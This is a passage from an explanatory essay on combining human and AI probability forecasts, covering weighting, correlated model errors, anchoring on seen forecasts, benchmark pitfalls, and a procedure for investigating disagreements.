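Even a weight of one fifth on the models made the forecast slightly worse. The Brier score of a mix is a quadratic function of λ, so these figures give a rough estimate of the best weight, which was about −0.1 for the last forecast and almost exactly zero over all the dates. In a simulation, traders bought the side a model favored whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than five points. If they sold two days later, they lost 11 to 14 cents on the dollar. Fees account for some of the loss, but prices also tended to move further away from the model's forecast.

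The four models together were as well calibrated as the market, but only about half as good at giving different probabilities to questions that turned out differently, which suggests they lacked facts. A language model that knew the outcomes reviewed the cases in which the models trailed the market most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information the models had not seen as to information they had misread. In one case, every search service returned projections that an album would sell at most 46,000 copies in its first week, while the market was 99% sure it would sell more than 50,000. It sold 61,000. The gap was very informative about what the models had missed, but it was not a reason to move the market price.

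The models were ahead of the market in at least one case. Early reviews of a new release put its score on a review site above the threshold in the question. The models raised their forecasts sharply at the next update, while the market stayed below 50%.

ForecastGym is a small sample, mostly of questions about sports and culture. Each model based its forecasts on text that a search service returned. Unlike Bridgewater's system, the models could not choose their own searches. The difference between a weight of one third and a weight of zero may therefore come from the quality of the research, the kind of question or luck. An analyst can't safely use either weight for a different pair of forecasters.

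### Looking into a disagreement or judging it

Bridgewater's system also has to deal with disagreements among its own ten forecasts. Its developers compared several ways of doing so on 498 questions from ForecastBench:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the ten forecasts and picks the best | 0.1191 |
| A language model reads the ten forecasts and gives its own answer | 0.1168 |
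| Simple average of the ten | 0.1140 |
| A language model finds where the ten disagree, searches for the disputed facts and revises the average only if it is highly confident | 0.1125 |

A language model that judged between the forecasts did worse than plain averaging because it gave too much weight to outliers. A model that looked up disputed facts, such as a base rate, did better than averaging. The difference of 0.0015 is small, and all ten forecasts came from the same system, so they probably disagreed less deeply than a human expert and an AI would. Still, people usually handle a machine's forecast by reading several arguments and choosing among them, which was the least successful of the three methods.

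### When a person has the last word

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. The tasks ranged from reading medical images to spotting fake reviews. Differences are in standard deviations, and a positive number means working together did better.

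| People and AI together, compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

People did better with an AI system than without one, although the estimated improvement of 0.64 may be too high because there were signs that journals favor studies with this result. But on average, whichever of the two was more accurate did better alone than the combination did. Giving people the AI's explanation or its confidence level made no significant difference.

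In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%, so the people with help would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. If the AI and the people made their mistakes independently, they disagreed on about 48% of the reviews, and the AI was right in 69% of those disagreements. Assuming people never changed an answer they shared with the AI, they must have settled only about 60% of the disagreements correctly to reach 69% overall.

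The same researchers also tested people on bird photographs, with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People alone were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at noticing when it is wrong. In SAGE, only the more skilled participants gained from seeing a formula's forecast, which fits this explanation.

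Feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, found that most of the experiments had overlooked ways to help participants learn, such as telling them how their answers turned out. People and AI tended to do better together in experiments that gave this feedback. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got feedback and with losses when they did not. The experiments may have differed in other ways, and the paper describes the effect of feedback as tentative. Forecasters of public events eventually learn the outcomes, although it may take months.

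### Why the pool gains and the person loses

Tiwari and colleagues found that a weaker language model improved a stronger crowd forecast, while Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining a person with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. These results seem to contradict each other, but the studies tested different ways of using the same kind of disagreement.

In the earlier example, the expert forecasts 70% on every question, the AI forecasts 55%, and the events happen 65% of the time. A fitted pool moves the expert's forecast a third of the way toward the AI's, to 65%. The expert could instead accept the AI's forecast on half of the questions and reject it on the rest, with no real ability to tell when to accept it.

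| How the expert uses the AI | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Ignores it and always says 70% | 0.2300 |
| Always says 65%, the fitted pool | 0.2275 |
| Always says 62.5%, the simple average | 0.2281 |
| Says 55% on half the questions and 70% on the rest | 0.2338 |

The expert who switches gives the AI the same average weight as the one who always says 62.5%, but does worse than the expert who ignores the AI. The AI's forecast contains the same information in every row, but switching turns that information into noise.

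A fitted pool can give the AI a weight of 0 or 1, so on the questions used to fit it, it can't do worse than the better of the two forecasters. A person who combines the forecasts by judgment has no such guarantee and can do worse than both. On new questions, the pool can still do worse than the better forecaster if the weights were badly estimated or the forecasters have changed. Shrinkage reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

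Most of the tasks in the meta-analysis also required a choice from a short list, such as fake or genuine, with no way to move partway between answers. Probabilities allow small corrections, so a forecast that should get a weight of only 0.2 can still be useful. The demand planners described earlier could also make small corrections, but an algorithm still weighted their judgment better than they did.

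But a weight fitted to many questions stays the same on the one question where the AI has found a decisive document. In the case of the retired admiral's campaign filing, a pool that gave the AI systems a weight of 0.2 would have raised the Metaculus crowd's 7% to only about 25%. On the repeal of the state law against abusive lawsuits, where Bright Line Watch rejected the AI system's reading, the same pool would have raised the crowd's 3% to 22%. The pooled forecast would have been too low in the first case and probably too high in the second, though reading the filing or the statute could have shown which side was right.

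## What happens when one forecaster has seen the other's answer?

Weighted pools of human and AI forecasts work best when each side forecasts independently. In practice, an economist may see an AI forecast while making their own, and an AI system that searches the web may have read the market price.

Suppose an expert privately puts the chance of a rate cut at 40%, then sees an AI forecaster's 70% and reports 65%. An analyst who compares the two reports finds a gap of 5 points instead of 30. The forecasters seem to agree, so the analyst has no reason to look for what led to the expert's original estimate.

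Averaging the two reports gives 67.5%, whereas averaging the two separate forecasts would have given 55%. The expert moved from 40% to 65%, which is 25 of the 30 points toward the AI's 70%, so the expert's report is five-sixths the AI's forecast and one-sixth the expert's own. The AI's forecast therefore has about 92% of the weight in an average that appears to weight the two equally.

If the expert always moved five sixths of the way to the AI's forecast, the analyst could multiply each reported gap by six to recover the original gap. But people round their forecasts. If the AI says 70% and the expert rounds to the nearest 5 points, a reported 65% could stand for anything from 62.5% to 67.5%, which puts the expert's original forecast anywhere from 25% to 55%. People also move different distances on different questions, so no single multiplier works for all of them.

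The expert may still have been right to move. If such events happen 60% of the time, 65% is a much better forecast than 40%. Staying close to a number one has already seen, known as anchoring, is a mistake only when the number gets more weight than it deserves. But even a sensible move makes the gap between the two forecasts less useful as evidence.

The disagreements that remain after an expert sees the AI's forecast would be more informative than the original ones if the expert knew what the AI had read, accepted its number when they had nothing to add, and disagreed only for a good reason. Each remaining disagreement would then mark a question on which the expert knows something the AI missed. Whether this happens depends on how people actually use a forecast they have seen.

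### Moving the same distance every time

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, hypothesize that people use naïve advice weighting. They average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm the same weight every time, whether or not they have valuable private information. According to the summary in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), people relied too much on the algorithm when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable.

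For example, an expert might forecast 40% and an AI 70% on every question. On half of the questions, the expert has private information and is right, so the events happen 40% of the time. On the other half, the expert has nothing to add and the AI's forecast is right, so they happen 70% of the time.

| How the expert uses the AI | With private information | Without it | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
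| Ignores it | 40% | 40% | 0.2700 |
| Copies it | 70% | 70% | 0.2700 |
| Always goes halfway | 55% | 55% | 0.2475 |
| Gives way only without private information | 40% | 70% | 0.2250 |

Always moving halfway to the AI's forecast beats ignoring it or copying it, which may be why people do this. But it captures only half of the possible improvement and leaves a 15-point gap on every question. The expert in the last row leaves a 30-point gap where the AI is missing something and no gap elsewhere.

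### Forecasting with a biased assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people an AI assistant and asked them to forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023. One group had GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

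When the researchers asked the biased assistant for its own forecasts, all six were too high, by 13% to 471%. The good assistant's were off by 4% to 55%. Yet people who used either assistant had errors 24% to 28% smaller than the control group's.

The table leaves out a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which distorted the results. Many participants seem to have answered with something like the price of a bitcoin instead. The typical forecast in the biased assistant's group was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups and happened to be much closer to the truth. The table measures errors in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

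| Group | Average individual's error | Error of the group's median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Good assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Control | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Biased assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

People with the biased assistant were individually more accurate than the control group, but their median forecast was nearly twice as far from the truth. The control group's errors were large but probably fell on both sides of the answer, so many of them cancelled out in the median. The biased assistant seems to have pulled its users toward the same wrong numbers, so their errors didn't cancel.

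The evidence for this is suggestive. The researchers dropped the Bitcoin question after seeing the results, and with it included, the group using the biased assistant had the best median. The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without one. Participants didn't record a forecast before talking to the assistant, so the experiment also can't show how much each person's forecast changed.

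### Radiologists who see an AI's reading

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists for the probability that patients had various chest conditions, and collected readings from the same radiologists with and without AI. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the experiment varied whether they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to the histories. Because many of the conditions have no definitive test, the researchers judged accuracy against the average of the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists.

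The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they moved their probabilities toward its reading, but on average seeing it did not make them more accurate. It helped when the AI was very confident and hurt when the AI was uncertain. It also helped unsure radiologists and hurt confident ones. Seeing the clinical history improved accuracy, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

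To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner, using odds instead of probabilities (an 80% probability is odds of 4 to 1):

ln(reported odds) = *b* × ln(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × ln(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its reading would be if the patient had the condition than if not. An ideal reasoner gives full weight to the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and to their own (*d* = 1), but counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new. The radiologists made two mistakes, which the researchers call automation neglect and signal dependence neglect. The first is giving the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (*b* below *d*). The second is treating the AI's reading as wholly separate evidence when both readings come from the same X-ray.

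These mistakes can occur together. Suppose half of all patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a shadow on the X-ray gives an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also gives 80%, relying on the same shadow. It has added no evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 80%. Treating the AI's answer as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 4, to 16 to 1, or 94%. A radiologist with a *b* of 0.5 would multiply them by only 2, to 8 to 1, or 89%. This radiologist gives the AI half the weight that separate evidence would deserve and is still overconfident.

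The difference between the two mistakes matters for policy. Agarwal and colleagues show that if people's only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, seeing its reading would always help them. Ignoring the overlap can make them worse. Given how the radiologists behaved, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's reading.

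*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice moved people's beliefs in the right direction, but people kept giving weight to their first impressions even though the AI was often more accurate. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment rather than because they distrusted the AI. If an expert still disagrees after seeing the AI's forecast, the disagreement may therefore reflect self-confidence rather than knowledge.

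Part of the radiology experiment suggests that the effect of seeing a number can wear off. Some radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays in four sessions at least two weeks apart, with different information each time. They moved toward the AI's reading when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. But one number among 60 unfamiliar X-rays is easy to forget, whereas an economist who has seen an AI's forecast for the next Fed meeting will probably remember it.

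### Rejecting a model after seeing it err

People can also move away from a machine's forecast. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict outcomes such as how well applicants would do in business school. Participants could tie their bonus to a statistical model's predictions or to a person's. Those who had first watched the model make predictions, and so had seen some of its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

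In a later paper, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, and that the size of the allowed change hardly mattered. Some small departures from a model may therefore reflect a wish for control. That would fit the many small changes that demand planners made to sales forecasts.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. People followed numerical advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The results are compatible if many people trust an algorithm until they have watched it fail, though Logg and her colleagues also cite earlier work in which people continued to prefer a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes. People who made forecasts for a living followed the algorithm less than others did, which made them less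 accurate.

A reasonable probability forecast can easily look like an error. An AI that gives 20% to events that happen 20% of the time will appear to have missed one time in five. Suppose the expert who moved from 40% to 65% sees one of these apparent misses and stops trusting the AI. At the next meeting, the expert again starts at 40% and the AI again forecasts 70%, but this time the expert sticks with 40%. The reported gap has grown from 5 points to 30, although neither side's information has changed.

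### Weather forecasters and their guidance

Weather forecasters have long faced this problem. By the 1970s, the US National Weather Service was sending its offices computer forecasts, along with statistical corrections that turned them into local temperatures and chances of rain. Forecasters call this material guidance. In a 1977 article, *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, Leonard Snellman, a senior meteorologist at the service, warned of "meteorological cancer", in which forecasters would stop practising meteorology and merely pass on what the computer produced.

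If forecasters copied the computer's guidance every day, their forecasts would barely differ from it, and nobody could tell from them whether the forecasters agreed with the computer or had not checked it. Forecasters would also get less practice at noticing when the computer was wrong.

The record since then is mixed. Novak and colleagues (2014) found that forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center, the service's national forecasting office, still improved on individual computer models for rain and temperature. Their changes to the temperature guidance helped most when they changed it by 8 degrees Fahrenheit or more. But the forecasters did no better than the best method that combined many model runs and corrected for known biases. Forecasters who had seen the guidance were therefore still adding information to it, though better processing of the models' output could match them.

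AI weather models, which learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, are now part of the guidance human forecasters use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one as a regular service in February 2025. In that year's Atlantic hurricane season, a Google DeepMind model predicted storm tracks better than the leading conventional models. As Hurricane Melissa moved toward Jamaica in October, a forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center wrote that about 40 of the model's 50 runs showed the storm reaching Category 5, but that the center was not yet ready to forecast that strength. Melissa hit Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane.

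The forecaster was too cautious on that occasion, but the written note recorded the AI's forecast, the center's lower one and the fact that the difference was deliberate. A later reviewer can learn from that disagreement, which would be impossible if the center had published only a number.

A forecaster who sees several AI weather models agree should be careful about how much weight to give their agreement. Many of these models learned from the same dataset, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' reconstruction of past weather, and start their forecasts from similar estimates of current conditions. They can share an error from either source.

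### AI forecasters that have seen the crowd's number

AI forecasters can also copy human forecasts. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that many test questions come from prediction websites, so a model may have seen the human forecasts in its training data or may find them through a search. For example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. An AI that found the market price could match the human crowd by repeating it, so the match would not show that the AI could forecast as well as the crowd on its own.

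Human forecasters can usually see the crowd's forecast too, but contests reward them for beating it. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing AI forecasters the same way, by openly giving them the market price and measuring how much they improve on it.

Such a measurement is possible on ForecastBench, where AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters, because each market question comes with the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus analyzed the 527 entries that had answered at least 50 resolved market questions by August 11, 2026, and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market.

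Dominus describes this as losing to the price that the entries were shown, which is slightly unfair to them because the benchmark compares each forecast with the price on the due date. That price is ten days newer than the one the entrants saw and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084). Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than they would have by submitting the older price unchanged.

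No entry beat the market after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The correction is needed because, among 527 entries, some with no real advantage will look good by chance. Dominus estimates that about two would come out ahead by luck alone, and only Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median did. To pass the correction, a single winner would need a p-value below about 0.0001 (5% divided by 527), and Cassi's was 0.004. However, other people had singled out both entries before Dominus ran the tests, so it is also reasonable to judge them without the correction, and on that basis both beat the market.

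The benchmark's organizers also ran their own models on the same questions with and without giving them the price. Scores are on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% gets 50.

| Forecast | Index score |
|---|---|
| Organizers' models without the price | 51.5 |
| Organizers' models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, unchanged | 70.9 |

Nearly all of these models' apparent skill on market questions came from the price, and their own adjustments made it slightly worse.

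It is harder to tell whether a particular outside entry copied the market price. Good Judgment pointed to one model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus found nine sets of forecasts with a correlation above 0.99, and one leading entry with 67% of its forecasts within half a point of a market price. But about half of the market questions had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would land near the market. Entrants also don't publish their prompts, so Dominus claims only that the forecasts resemble the price.

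The superforecasters saw the market price as well. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." AI systems and superforecasters may give similar forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions partly because they started from the same price.

Hiding one forecaster's answer from the other may not be enough to keep their forecasts independent. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave language models investment reports and asked them to rate the company. When the report included the analyst's own rating, many models agreed with the analyst more than 90% of the time on average. When the researchers removed only the rating, models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic still agreed at rates from the mid-80s to the low 90s. The remaining text still contained the analyst's arguments, which pointed to the same conclusion. Similarly, an AI forecaster that never sees the market price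 can pick up much of the market's opinion from articles by people who have seen it.

### What is lost when a model sees the price

In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, combining the forecasts added roughly half as much value when the language models saw the existing forecast, though the runs with and without it also differed in other ways.

| Measure | Models had not seen the existing forecast | Models had seen it |
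|---|---|---|
| Models' own Brier score | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Correlation with the existing forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Average size of the gap | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Models' weight in the best combination | 0.133 | 0.063 |
| Combination value | 0.00153 | 0.00072 |

Seeing the price made the models more accurate but less useful to someone who already had it. Only someone who has to rely on a model alone should let it see the price.

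The fall in combination value also suggests that the models did more than move a fixed share of the way toward the price. If they had closed 40% of every gap, for example, E[de]² and E[d²] would have shrunk by the same factor, and the combination value, which is their ratio, would have stayed the same. The best weight on the models would have risen to make up for the smaller gaps. Instead, that weight fell by half. The models probably lost their useful disagreements along with the useless ones, and the gaps that remained were worse evidence than before. Tiwari and colleagues say that their results are consistent with imitation but don't prove that imitation alone caused the loss.

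### Why agreeing AI systems are not independent witnesses

Suppose an expert gives 40% and three AI forecasters from different companies each give about 70%. If the AI systems have similar training data and make similar mistakes, the second and third forecasts add little to the first, so the disagreement is closer to one opinion against one than three against one.

When *k* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has errors with a correlation of ρ (rho), their average is as good as the average of

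*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Three forecasters with unrelated errors count as three. With a correlation of 0.77, they count as about 1.2, and even a hundred of them would count as only 1.3.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work like a single oracle with some noise. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, but the correlation was 0.78 after leaving out the questions where this was most suspected.

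That figure overstates how alike the models are. Spiro measures each error from the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. If an event happens, everyone who gave less than 100% was too low, however they reached their number. Suppose two people write down random, unrelated numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen half the time. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier work, but the comparison means little unless that work measured errors the same way on the same kind of question.

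All three models gave too much probability to Yes, by 12, 7 and 14 points on average, which is a stronger sign of shared error. Averaging their forecasts can't remove a bias they share.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, looked for the models that contribute most to a group. Fifteen language models forecast questions from the prediction market Manifold, and Douven fitted weights to combine their forecasts. The weights correlated more strongly with how unusual a model's errors were (a rank correlation of 0.48) than with how accurate it was (−0.08). With only 15 models, a correlation at least as strong as 0.48 would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

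Another caveat is that much of the improvement from these weights could have come from keeping forecasts closer to 50%. On the 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training had ended, the simple average had a Brier score of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The fitted weights brought it to 0.241. A formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts, and whose answers were always between 27% and 73%, scored 0.243.

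AI systems may also agree because they have seen each other's answers, which is a risk when several AI agents discuss a question before forecasting. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) let language models see which options other copies had recommended, and compared the models with people in a 2006 experiment who could see how often others had downloaded a song. The models departed from their independent judgments about nine times as much as the people did when the influence was weak, and about four times as much when it was strong. The tasks differed, so the ratios are rough. The models varied widely, and GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence.

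Forecasters can still agree for a good reason. FutureSearch and Preseen were both right about the retired admiral's campaign when the Metaculus crowd was wrong, and they cited the same filing. But the evidence was the filing, which would have been just as convincing if only one AI had found it.

### Have the models' errors reached human crowds?

Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts shifted toward the language models' later forecasts. Most of that shift could be because both were moving toward the truth, so Spiro used a regression to separate movement toward the models from movement toward the eventual outcome. After this adjustment, the crowd had closed about 2% of its distance to the models (coefficient 0.023, 95% interval −0.027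 to 0.073).

The study found no clear influence, but it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also took the crowd's later forecast from soon after February 1, 2023, before the models in the study existed and when few forecasters can have relied on ChatGPT for long. The result is therefore very weak evidence about forecasters in 2026, many of whom use language models routinely.

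Spiro then compared the average errors of the models and the crowd on five subjects, such as economics and health. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Five subjects are too few to show a real change, and chance could easily explain the drop, according to a statistical test.

On the 16 technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd's and the models' forecasts were both 25 points too high on average, and the average gap between them was close to zero. This similarity can't have come from people copying the models. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from what people had written.

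## How should a particular disagreement be investigated?

An investigation needs a forecast from each side, made without seeing the other's. A sensible first step is to check how each side read the question, since comparing sources wastes time if the two sides are answering different questions. Suppose that on April 1 an analyst asks whether a dockworkers' union and the port employers will sign a new contract by June 30. A labour lawyer who knows the port gives 80%, and an AI forecaster gives 40%.

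1. Record both forecasts with their dates, reasons and sources. The analyst runs the AI five times, gets 32%, 38%, 40%, 43% and 47%, and uses the median.
2. Ask each side what would count as a Yes. The rules require a signed contract, which the union's members must first approve in a vote. The lawyer had been counting a provisional deal, and gives only 60% for a signed contract by June 30.
3. Exchange sources. A mediator has told the lawyer that the two sides have settled their pension dispute. The AI has found a union notice that voting can't begin before May 20. Each side learns the other's fact and revises its forecast.
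4. Exchange base rates. The lawyer started from this union's last five contracts, four of which the parties signed on time, and the AI from 30 port contracts, of which 12 were on time. Both then look at 20 contracts in which the parties had settled the biggest dispute three months before the deadline. Eleven of those were on time.
5. Compare inferences. The lawyer expects the employers to give way on automation before the busy summer season, and the AI expects them to wait. The remaining gap is smaller than the spread of the AI's own runs, so the analyst stops here.
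6. Log how much of the gap each step removed.
7. When the question resolves, score every forecast in the log. After many questions, compare the scores by cause.

| Stage | Lawyer | AI | Gap | Cause logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | 80% | 40% | −40 | |
| After agreeing on the rules | 60% | 40% | −20 | Different readings, 20 points |
| After exchanging sources | 56% | 46% | −10 | Different information, 10 points |
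| After comparing base rates | 55% | 51% | −4 | Different base rates, 6 points |
| Remaining | 55% | 51% | −4 | Inference or noise, 4 points |

In steps 3 and 4, each side sees the other's evidence but not its forecast. The analyst should pass on only facts, because arguments reveal the forecast. Even so, the lawyer may guess from the union's notice that the AI's forecast is lower.

The shares in the last column depend on the order of the steps. If the two sides had compared base rates before sources, base rates might have explained more of the gap. An analyst can test this by changing the order for the AI, which starts afresh on every run, but not for the lawyer, who already knows about the notice. Five runs are too few for such a test. These runs have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of 3.5 points. The AI's rise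 from 40% to 46% could therefore be chance. With 20 runs in each set, the standard error falls to 1.8 points.

Misreadings like the lawyer's are common enough to check for first. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 contest for AI forecasters, and dropped one of the 100 it had given the Pros because of an ambiguity. Organizers can also misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of its panel of AI experts would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, the institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as if it were the probability of that scenario, and later corrected the wording.

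The log also needs a category for differences in aims. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about podcast debates on AI risk, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The first three correspond roughly to steps 2, 3 and 5. Moral premises shouldn't affect a probability, but they do if an expert raises an estimate as a warning.

### What the AI's forecast depends on

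Step 5 requires knowing which points the AI's forecast depends on, and asking the AI may not reveal them. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) call these points cruxes. They asked language models to predict the points on which their own forecasts would differ from run to run. They then ran the forecasts 9 times for each of 59 college basketball games and about 30 times for each of 15 Metaculus questions, and had a model compare pairs of runs to find where they took opposite sides.

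The two lists of cruxes overlapped less than they would have by chance. For the basketball games, the researchers grouped cruxes that meant the same thing, and 13% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists. Shuffling the list labels at random would have given 39%. For the Metaculus questions, the overlap was 40%, compared with 71% for shuffled labels. Before one game, the model predicted that the runs would disagree about free throws, but one point they actually disagreed on was how often Iowa State had forced its opponent to lose the ball in an earlier game.

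For basketball, the model had read all the scouting reports the runs used, so missing evidence can't explain the failure. Extracting the cruxes from a single finished run worked better but still missed many. Most models in the study were small, and Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, regardless of how much it would have moved the forecast.

For the port contract, an analyst could run the AI about ten times and list the points on which the runs differ. That list would miss anything on which all the runs agree. For example, every run might assume that the employers want a deal before summer when the lawyer knows they don't. The analyst should therefore also compare each run with the lawyer's reasons.

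Once the analyst knows the crux, they can settle it for the AI and see whether the forecast changes. Supplying the missing fact directly is probably better than switching the AI to another search engine. When Metaculus tried eleven search set-ups with the same language model, most of the scores were too close to tell apart. Setting a model to reason for longer helped in all eight pairs that Metaculus compared.

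### Why the largest gaps mislead

The largest gaps, which analysts with limited time will naturally investigate first, are disproportionately cases in which one side has blundered by misreading the question, mixing up units or missing an event that has already happened. For example, if one side blundered on 50 of 1,000 questions and both sides did competent work on the rest, those 50 would make up more than 5% of the largest gaps.

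| | Competent work | One side blundered |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 950 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 10 points | 40 points |
| Gaps above 30 points | about 3 | about 23 |
| Best λ (share of the gap to close toward the AI) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Blunders affect 5% of the questions but produce about nine in ten of the gaps above 30 points. The best λ is 0.2, assuming that the AI made 40 of the 50 blunders and the expert made 10, because the expert should then ignore the AI's forecast in four out of five of these cases and adopt it in the fifth. On the other 950 questions, the AI and the expert are equally good and their errors are unrelated, so the best forecast is halfway between theirs.

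An analyst who studied only the large gaps would conclude that the AI should get a fifth of the weight. Applied to the ordinary questions, that rule improves the expert's Brier score by 0.0016 a question instead of the possible 0.0025. Ignoring the AI whenever it disagrees would give no improvement. Fitting λ to all 1,000 questions gives 0.36, because the formula weights each question by its squared gap and the 50 blunders count almost as much as the other 950. The resulting loss is only 0.0002 a question here, but it would be larger if the blunders were more frequent or more one-sided.

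In Bright Line Watch's comparison, all seven of the very large gaps examined resulted from a missed event, a badly written question or a disputed reading of the rules. These cases do little to explain why the crowd and the AI systems differ by 15 points on an event that nobody thinks has happened yet.

An analyst can group questions by the size of the gap between the AI and expert forecasts and draw at random from each group, such as ten questions with gaps above 30 points, ten between 15 and 30, and ten between 5 and 15. The analyst then weights the findings by the total number of questions in each group. The draw should happen before the questions resolve, because choosing those on which one side scored worst favors surprising outcomes, which can make a sound forecast look like an error.

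### How many questions it takes

In spring 2026, the AI team trailed the Pros, averaging −1.25 head-to-head points a question over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Dividing half the interval's width, 3.62 points, by 1.98 gives a standard error of 1.83. Multiplying that by the square root of 99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points a question.

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference is as large as they suppose. The number of questions this takes is

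*n* = (2.8 × standard deviation / true difference)²

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% significance test, and 0.84, for 80% power.

| True difference (points a question) | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 |
| 5 | 103 |
| 2.5 | 414 |
| 1.25 (spring 2026 result) | about 1,650 |
| 0.26 (summer 2026 result) | about 38,000 |

At 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting 1,650 questions would take more than five years, and the AI forecasters would be quite different by then. The Pros' 1.25-point lead is also only an estimate. If their true lead were 4.87 points, about 110 questions would be enough.

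Claims about a single topic are much harder to support. The spring contest had about six questions in each of its 17 categories, so it had 80% power to detect a difference within a category only if it was at least about 21 points, roughly the Pros' lead over the whole AI team in spring 2025. Confirming a 5-point human advantage on geopolitics would take about 100 geopolitical questions. Showing that the advantage is 5 points larger on geopolitics than on another topic would take about 200 questions on each topic.

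Testing many topics also produces false discoveries. Even if the two sides were equally good at everything, an analyst who tested all 17 categories separately would have about a 58% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. A stricter threshold prevents this, but it raises the number of questions needed to detect a 5-point difference from about 100 to about 190 in each category.

An economist who has forecast 80 central bank meetings over ten years has a long record by most standards. If the differences between the economist's scores and an AI's had a standard deviation of 18 points, those 80 forecasts could reliably detect an average difference of 5.7 points, roughly the gap between giving 70% and 66% to the outcome that occurs. One person's forecasts probably vary more than a team's median. With a standard deviation of 42, as in the spring 2025 contest, the smallest detectable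 difference is about 13 points. Both figures assume that the meetings are independent.

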